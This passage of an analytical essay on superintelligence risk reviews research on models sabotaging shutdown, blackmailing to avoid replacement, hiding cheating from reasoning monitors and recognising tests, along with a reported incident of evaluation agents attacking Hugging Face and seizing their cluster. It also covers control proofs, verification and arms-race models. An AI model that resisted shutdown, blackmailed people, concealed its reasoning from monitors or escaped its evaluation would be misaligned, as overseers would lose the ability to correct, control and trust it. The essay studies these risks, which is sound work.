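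Stuart Russell's standard reply is that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. The robot only has to see that being switched off would end the errand; it doesn't need a survival instinct. When Russell and others made this argument to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful robot a single objective with no safeguards and no way of adding more when it misbehaved.

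LeCun is right that "almost any goal" claims too much. A robot that must fetch one cup within ten minutes, and that loses points for any disturbance on the way, has almost nothing to gain from disabling its off switch. But companies are trying to build agents that run large projects for months with little supervision, and staying in operation and having more resources are useful for that work. Adding safeguards later also requires a system that accepts them, and building such a system is the unsolved problem of corrigibility.

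Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have given mixed results. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models were just following the instruction to complete the problems. When they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Schlatter et al. then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that some still interfered with the shutdown.

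The results show that a model can obstruct shutdown because shutdown would interfere with a task, which is all that Omohundro's argument requires. They don't show a desire to survive.

### Whether people would notice, and could put it right

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. They also found that models now distinguished tests from real use more often, so developers might miss dangerous capabilities before release.

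Finding out what a model's goals are is much harder if the model can recognise tests. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and found messages showing that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. In one version, it threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. When the researchers had it first state whether the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it called the situation real and 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano made the same general point in Toronto, saying that developers may not be able to infer from a system's behaviour under evaluation how it will behave once they deploy it.

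The same uncertainty applies to encouraging results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3 to read and apply written principles against deception. The rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Such a large drop from a fairly simple method counts against the idea that nobody can correct bad behaviour. But the trained model also stated more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduces misbehaviour. They could not say how much of the improvement would remain when nothing suggested a test.

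Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another source of evidence. A monitor, often another model, can read this reasoning and look for plans to cheat. This works surprisingly well, but Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that it is easy to undermine. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI said in 2026 that its newest models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. If that trend continues, developers will lose one of their best ways to detect faults as models become more capable of harm.

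Narayanan and Kapoor think this focuses too much on the inside of the model. Engineers have other ways to keep a machine safe, such as giving it only the access its task needs, adding circuit breakers that cut it off when it behaves unusually, and having separate systems check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of future human work to be this kind of supervision. It should work well against systems of roughly human ability, but against a superintelligence it depends on supervisors who can tell an unusual action from a brilliant one, and on checking systems that don't share the fault of the system they check.

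### Using AI to align AI

Many developers hope that AI will solve the problem for them through automated alignment research, in which AI systems devise and test ways to align their successors. Anthropic published a study of this approach in August 2026. The appeal is that if AI speeds up the research that makes systems more capable, it might speed up safety research by just as much. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano takes the view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find a solution while the intelligence explosion is under way.

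People can score an AI's research on problems whose answers they know or can check, such as whether a new training method reduces cheating on a benchmark. It is harder to score research on whether a method will keep a superintelligence honest when it could safely lie, because nobody can run that test beforehand. An AI that had learned to please the people scoring it might produce research that looks convincing to them.

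Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people may be able to judge ideas they couldn't have come up with themselves. That advantage shrinks if they can't follow the work at all. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano expects people to be unable to follow large parts of AI development, which would leave them relying on some AI systems to review others. His nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative. He puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

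Even a correct warning might not lead anyone to act. An essay on the blog Cold Takes, *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, predicts that some warning signs will appear before a disaster, but that they will be confusing and will arrive while companies have strong incentives to keep going. The companies might then fix the visible problems and move on.

### Whether a failure would be final

People usually make technology safe by letting it fail and finding out why. Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk* that this might not work for AI, because a system with the wrong goals could work against the people trying to fix it, and might outmatch them. A crashed plane or nuclear contamination doesn't work against the people dealing with it, even though contamination can spread.

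Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that intelligence is different from power, which is the ability to change the world. A system gets power from money, machinery, legal authority and access to other computers, which people can refuse to hand over. They point out that humans today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful because of the technology and institutions they have built. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any intelligence could greatly outdo people equipped with good tools at forecasting politics or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because the outcomes depend heavily on chance or on people's resistance.

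They therefore favour resilience, which means reducing the harm a failure can do and improving the ability to recover from it. For example, governments could strengthen defences against hacking and keep critical services running when one supplier fails. They warn against trying to make AI safe by concentrating it in a few hands, because a system with few points of control is vulnerable if one fails.

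Physical limits would help them, too. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. But intelligence stays separate from power only while people keep it separate, and they have commercial reasons not to. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had handed its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could collectively stop anyone who tried to take it back from them.

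He has since added a political obstacle. Gibbs reports that he told his Toronto audience that an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and confuse people about who was to blame. People watching the authorities try to shut it down might not know whether the AI had gone wrong or the government was abusing its powers. Resilience would then depend on millions of people quickly agreeing about what was happening, which they often fail to do.

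The nearest thing to a real case of escape happened in July 2026. According to METR's independent investigation, some 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents gained control of the cluster that ran their evaluation. OpenAI contained them and later paused some training. Christiano described the harm from this and similar incidents as very small in scale, BetaKit reports.

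People who believe in resilience can argue that the defences worked, since the companies found out, stopped the agents and carried on. Those who fear an irreversible failure can answer that the agents did this without orders, even though they were much less capable than a superintelligence. The incident makes it hard to argue that AI systems only step outside their tasks in contrived blackmail scenarios. It provides little evidence about whether people could have recovered if the system had been far more capable.

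### Christiano's estimate

Christiano gave the fullest recent statement of the argument in the Hinton Lectures. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists them for the evenings of 9 to 11 November in Toronto. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which gives him an unusual view of the company, but he spoke for himself and not for OpenAI.

He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after the takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

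He believes there is a high risk of this within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip". He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the chance is much lower, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply a number, and that any figure, whether 10% or 90%, is somebody's subjective opinion.

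His reasons largely match the five premises. He expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has automated mathematics, which could soon produce billions of agents that think faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. He thinks training will give these systems a strong tendency to seek high scores, and that no proposed fix is dependable yet. They would have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design. Companies may be unable to slow down when they need to, partly because thieves could take their models and continue developing them.

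Omohundro predicted conflict from almost any goal, which left him open to LeCun's objection. Christiano instead starts from the goal of getting high scores, which today's training seems to encourage. A system with that goal has a direct reason to seize the process that awards the scores, and then to stop people from taking it back. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

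Zvi largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways that story could end better. The system might secure its reward and stop seeking further control, or avoid the plan because it was risky, or people might notice the trouble while undoing it was still practical. Zvi suspects that many people disagree with Christiano's claim that such an incident could grow until nobody could recover from it. That seems right, and this claim also has the least direct evidence.

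His estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). On 16 November he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers continued at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, attributes the change partly to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

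The figures are at least consistent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, a risk above 10% at full speed implies a chance of more than 30% that superintelligence would take over once built, which is compatible with a coin flip. But consistent figures can still be wrong, and an estimate that more than doubles in two months could easily change again. The lectures are better evidence that a well-informed specialist finds the danger urgent than of how large the danger is.

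### From today's models to a superintelligence

Almost all the evidence on both sides comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. It does show that AI can deceive its developers or obstruct a shutdown without being programmed to, since models have done both, and that training can greatly reduce some kinds of this behaviour.

Experiments showing that a model can blackmail someone are weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is, because researchers testing for it naturally construct a situation in which blackmail is the obvious move. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, where enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and read too much into what the animals did. They ask for proper control conditions and more caution in inferring motives from a model's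 output. The Hugging Face incident is less open to this criticism, though it too began inside an evaluation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has harmful goals, and gives it a test that a safe model passes 99% of the time. If a harmful model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 34%. If a harmful model recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, the estimate stays at 50%, however often the developer repeats the test. Testing is therefore less informative the better a model is at recognising tests, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at it.

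Developers can gather better evidence by testing models that are too weak to hide what they are doing, and by checking whether methods that work on one generation still work on the next. A long record of success would be a good reason for confidence, especially if progress were slow. But developers would still face the step that Carlsmith considers the hardest to justify in his plan, which is moving from situations where a system could not have seized control to the first one where it could.

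## What mathematical impossibility results show

Tests can't show how a system would behave once it could seize control, but a proof might, because it can cover situations nobody has tried. Engineers already prove that some programs, such as train-scheduling software, work as intended. But several papers argue that it is mathematically impossible, in general, to read an AI's program before running it and prove that it will never harm anyone. They rely on a theorem from the 1930s about the simpler question of whether a program will ever stop.

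### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops. One that keeps adding 1 and has no instruction to stop runs for ever. Other programs are harder to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The unproved Goldbach conjecture holds that no such number exists, so anyone who knew whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because there is no exception below 4 × 10^18 but there might be a larger one.

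The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that there isn't one. Suppose there were such a procedure, called Predictor, which always answers "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which gives Predictor a copy of Contrary's own text, then loops for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Predictor is wrong about Contrary either way, so no procedure can be right about every program.

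This doesn't mean that any particular program is unpredictable. A different procedure might be right about Contrary and wrong about something else.

### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the theorem to harm. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Choose any computation, and write a program with two steps:

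1. run the chosen computation in isolation, where it can't affect anything outside;
2. when it finishes, harm people.

The program reaches the second step only if the computation stops, so it is harmful exactly when the computation stops. The checker's verdict on the program would therefore reveal whether the computation stops. Since this works for any computation, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

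To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could carry out any computation that a computer can, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. But their definition of containment requires the controller to block the system whenever it would do harm and to let it run whenever it would not. A sealed box that never let the system act would fail this test, even though it would keep everyone safe from the system.

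The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to the programs on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a guarantee of absolute safety, confident that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence but grant that computability theory can't answer that question.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything else a program might do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can decide which is which. The same argument, with lying in place of harm in step two, shows that no checker can identify every program that lies. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem covers what a program does, not how it is described. For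 example, a checker can easily decide whether a program's description has more than 100 states.

Watching a program can prove that it has broken a prohibition, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle shows that a duty to answer every request eventually is harder to check, because watching can't establish in general that a program will keep the duty or that it has broken it. There may always be another request, and a late answer may still arrive. A rule requiring a system to obey a stop order within ten seconds is therefore better than one requiring it to obey eventually, because an inspector can see when the system misses the deadline.

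### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy (2022) claims in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He supports this with "arguments as well as supporting evidence" from several fields rather than a single proof. His case includes proofs that no general procedure can verify every program and that no system can obey every possible order.

The rest of the argument is informal. To conclude from these results that AI is uncontrollable, one also has to believe that a superintelligence would be among the programs nobody can verify, that people couldn't build a verifiable one instead, and that anything short of full control would be inadequate. The first two are predictions about engineering. The third depends on Yampolskiy's very strict standard of safety, which is a judgement about acceptable risk that no theorem could establish. He may still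 be right that people would lose control, but the reasons to think so are mostly informal ones, about goals, detection and recovery.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem in the study by Alfonseca and co-authors only rules out a perfect checker for all possible programs. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the co-authors, goes further and says the study shows that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". If that were true, governments would have a strong reason to forbid superintelligence and little reason to fund research on controlling it.

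The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), soon after the paper came out. CSER pointed out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers can predict a good deal about a specific program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to verify. They could also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

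Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and dismissed restricted programs, arguing that people will want superintelligence to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, and that this requires a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. Those requirements are a good reason to expect verification to be hard, but they don't make it impossible. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can still restrict it to an approved list. CSER concedes that a complex program may have consequences that nobody manages to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting them.

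A time limit also removes the theoretical obstacle. If every program must stop after an hour, a checker can run it in isolation for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this for every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Real computers also have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour has a computable answer in principle, but this helps very little in practice. A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 40 letters of text, has 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

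Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and ensuring that it always halts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a proof covers only the system as it stands. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell in general whether it will still be safe after the next change. This is a serious problem for recursive self-improvement, but the operator could address it by refusing every change that doesn't come with a new proof, though this would also block some harmless improvements.

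### A checker that may answer "unknown"

Refusing to run every program that a checker can't classify means rejecting some safe ones. For example, suppose each program takes no input, and a checker runs it in isolation for up to 1,000 steps. If the program does something harmful, the checker answers "harmful". If it finishes without doing so, the checker answers "safe". Otherwise the checker answers "unknown", and the operator doesn't run the program.

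| Program | Is it harmful? | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a greeting and stops | No | Safe |
| Counts to 10, then does harm | Yes | Harmful |
| Counts to 5,000, then stops | No | Unknown |
| Counts to 5,000, then does harm | Yes | Unknown |
| Looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does harm if it finds one | Only if the conjecture is false | Unknown |

The operator runs only the first program. No harmful program ever runs, however cunning its author. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but here all the errors are refusals of safe programs. The third program is harmless and the fifth probably is too, but the operator runs neither.

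Raising the limit to 10,000 steps would clear the third program, but the checker would still refuse a harmless program that counts to 20,000. A more sophisticated checker could analyse the counting loop and establish that it ends. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker of this kind, however sophisticated, would fail to approve infinitely many safe programs, and shows how to write one of them. The program searches for proof that the checker approves it, and does harm if it finds any. A checker that never approves a harmful program can't approve this one, so the program searches for ever and does no harm. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related result, that any fixed verifier fails to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity.

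These results don't show how many useful programs people would lose. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, reliable methods reached a safety verdict on 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, a test lasting 128 steps missed no harmful ones. An AI's programs would be neither random nor that short, so the figures mainly show that hard cases are rare unless someone creates them deliberately. The Linux operating system is a working example, since it accepts certain extensions to its core only if it can prove them safe.

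A superintelligence could write programs that are hard to verify, but that alone wouldn't get a harmful program past an operator who runs only verified ones. For that, it would need an error in the checker or a kind of harm that the checker's rules don't cover.

Refusals can themselves do harm, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a study of filters on language model output. They advise policymakers not to require that a system never produce a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect, and instead to state what error rate a rule tolerates, in what use and against what sort of attacker. They also show that a monitor can exactly enforce a rule against specific actions if it sees each action and can stop it.

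### Building only what people can prove safe

The most ambitious response would make the refusal rule a policy for all powerful AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. People would write the specification with AI's help, and AI would write the program and the proof. A simple checker not written by AI would verify the proof, and chips would run only code with a verified proof. DNA synthesisers and drones would require proofs in the same way.

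The plan relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks proofs across mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. People wouldn't have to follow the proof or trust the system that found it, which would avoid a weakness of automated alignment research. AI's recent results in mathematics make finding proofs look more feasible than it did in 2023.

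The programs may be a bigger obstacle than the proofs. Frontier models are neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. They hope that AI can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, but they admit that a system able to do this for itself might already be an AGI, by which time it could be too late. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites results showing that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks can be computationally very hard, though he notes that these describe the worst case. Until frontier models can be verified, a rule against running unproved AI would in effect ban them.

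Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find. That seems right for a machine that the mathematics describes completely. But a proof may exist and be too long to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. The argument supports the narrower claim that only a proof can give a guarantee. It doesn't settle whether people need a guarantee or could accept a low risk, as they do with aircraft.

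### Defining harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the programming language contains an instruction to harm humans. Real programs contain instructions to send a message or turn a valve, and whether those cause harm depends on what happens next. Even a checker that could solve the halting problem would need a definition of harm and a description of the world.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components for guaranteeing that an AI is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The paper compares AI today to bridges in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed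 within the decade. Better theory later helped cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

They admit that "harm" is vague. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then somebody has to find out what it believes. Großmann gives an example in which the relevant facts don't exist yet. An AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. He also argues that human values conflict and change, so there is no fixed specification to write down.

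The world may also be too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. In a simple case where the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, they calculate that a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this guaranteed minimum is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

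They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's model might be unreadable to humans, and they concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either clarity or accuracy. One remedy is to require the proof to hold for everything a person might do, which would make proofs harder to obtain and lead to more refusals.

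Narrower specifications are much easier to write. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would close off one of the main ways for an AI to gather resources, and would also help against human hackers. But it would not stop an AI from persuading someone with valid credentials to let it in.

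## Competition between developers and states, and proposals for joint control

A developer that runs only what it can prove safe will sometimes reject a system that a less careful rival would run. If the rival builds a superintelligence first, the careful developer's precautions won't protect anyone from it. Governments face the same problem with one another, so many proposals for controlling superintelligence address competition as much as engineering.

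### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

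Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind losing if e is 0, and regards losing as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader has 1 while its closest rival has 0.8. If the leader chooses complete safety, it scores 0, and the rival can win with any safety level below 0.8. The leader can get back in front by cutting its own safety a little, the rival can respond by cutting again, and so on. To beat a leader with safety s, the rival has to go just below s − 0.2, so winning is worth about s − 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The cuts stop when the rival no longer gains from making another:

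s − 0.2 ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ 0.2 / e

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the rivals mind losing half as much, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

A careful leader could refuse to cut safety at all. With e at 1 and a single rival, this helps, because the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.8 and the chance of disaster is only a little over 20%. But if there is a third team with a capability of 0.75, the second team has to hold it off with a lead of only 0.05 once the leader drops out of contention, so the second team's safety falls to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. Whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer depends on how close the others are to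 each other, which the careful developer cannot control.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out how the average risk for teams with random capabilities depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
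| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams add to the danger here, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of where teams stand. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that can see a rival just behind it. Teams without this knowledge have less to gain from cutting corners. This complicates proposals to open AI projects to inspection, since inspectors would find out who is ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The result wouldn't apply if an agreement fixed the level of safety and inspectors could enforce it, because teams would no longer choose their own.

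These percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. One assumption is that the first AI settles everything, so second place is worthless except to a team that doesn't much mind losing. If several similar systems appeared within a few months of each other, there would be less reason to rush. Another assumption is that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, although some safety work improves the product, such as by preventing an agent from deleting customers' files. The danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. For example, if capabilities are spread between 0 and 2, the 67% in the top right of the table becomes 42%.

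The model is also too optimistic in assuming that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers disagree about what is safe. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does is 41%. The decision then depends on the developer who most overestimates the system's safety, even if nobody is reckless.

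The model also leaves out governments and binding agreements. It therefore describes competition between countries reasonably well, since they have no government above them, but it is less accurate for companies that a single country can regulate.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could go wrong in three ways. The United States could lose it, the race could start a war, or one side could win by building a superintelligence that it doesn't control.

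The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can count each other's missiles and aircraft, but they have only imprecise tests for AI capability, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. Secret cyberattacks would make this worse, because a government might not know that its own systems were already compromised. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a nuclear state that was falling behind might even hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race would also increase tension over an island that the two powers might already fight about.

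A state that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack before the rival could finish it, though Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt this. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another to stop what looks like harmless computing. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Policymakers' disbelief also makes governments less likely to guard against loss of control.

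A race would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time for alignment research and drawing money and people away from it. It would also encourage secrecy and hinder cooperation on safety between the two countries that most need it. Others could also cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

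Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Some of these people work for technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes the story. The United States has not always behaved like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some powerful chips to China under certain conditions.

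This evidence mostly concerns public words and actions, which might not reveal a secret Chinese project. The evidence could also go out of date quickly. However, the warning doesn't depend on China's present intentions. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing, they may decide that they have to race too.

### The case for leading

The opposing view is that democracies have to build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship with that advantage could make its rule permanent. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country that was well ahead could use some of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety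 regime from a position of strength. Amodei proposed a similar strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would stay ahead by securing its supply of chips and limiting its adversaries' access to them, and would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

The race model supports part of this. A leader takes more safety precautions as its lead grows, and a country that dropped out might leave the race to two closely matched, reckless rivals. But in the model, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, and a country that tries to get far ahead may raise enmity by frightening the others. If the United States doubled its lead but made China twice as afraid of losing, its level of safety would be no higher than before.

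Rendall and colleagues add practical objections. The plan requires China to stand by while the United States builds a superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a war in which American losses are bearable. An American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Espionage might also erase the American advantage. Finally, the plan assumes that the United States would want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration whose stated aim is global dominance in AI.

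The last objection seems the most serious, because the safety half of Aschenbrenner's argument fails without that assumption. His argument gives democracies a stronger reason to avoid falling far behind while they negotiate than to pull further ahead.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence if it could prevent it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

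"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could deter each other from using AI to seek dominance. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects. If one looked like a bid for dominance, the state could secretly corrupt the training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Since each side knows the other could do this, neither should think a bid for dominance is worth starting. The paper argues that something like this situation already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, the paper suggests that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities.

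The idea is attractive because it doesn't need trust, or a treaty that the United States and China seem unlikely to sign soon. It also addresses a danger the three describe, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They would have less reason to take that risk if sabotage would stop them from winning anyway.

But a state has to recognise a bid for dominance before it can stop one, and the decisive step may be a change in what an existing data centre is doing. Suppose that one AI project in twenty is a real bid, and that spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also mistake 10% of the ordinary projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects. If states attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit ordinary ones. Better spying would reduce these errors,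 but the race also gives each side reasons to hide what it is doing.

Timing makes deterrence by sabotage harder than nuclear deterrence. A state can still retaliate after a nuclear attack if its submarines survive, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes. Once the rival has a superintelligence that can defend it, the threat has little force. A nervous government therefore has a reason to strike early, on weak evidence, and a government working in secret has a reason to move fast. If AI research sped up as much as Christiano thinks possible, a government might have only a few months to act after a clear warning.

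It is also unclear whether sabotage would be enough. A cyberattack might delay a project by weeks, but the developer could then restore its model from a copy, and the attacker would have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed state. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney express their doubts in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). If the target doesn't believe the attacker would resort to bombing, the threat of lesser sabotage will deter it much less. If it does, any unexplained fault in a data centre could become a crisis.

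The threat of sabotage could perhaps give two governments a reason to negotiate, but relying on it for long is dangerous. It also offers no protection against a superintelligence that escapes from a project nobody had noticed.
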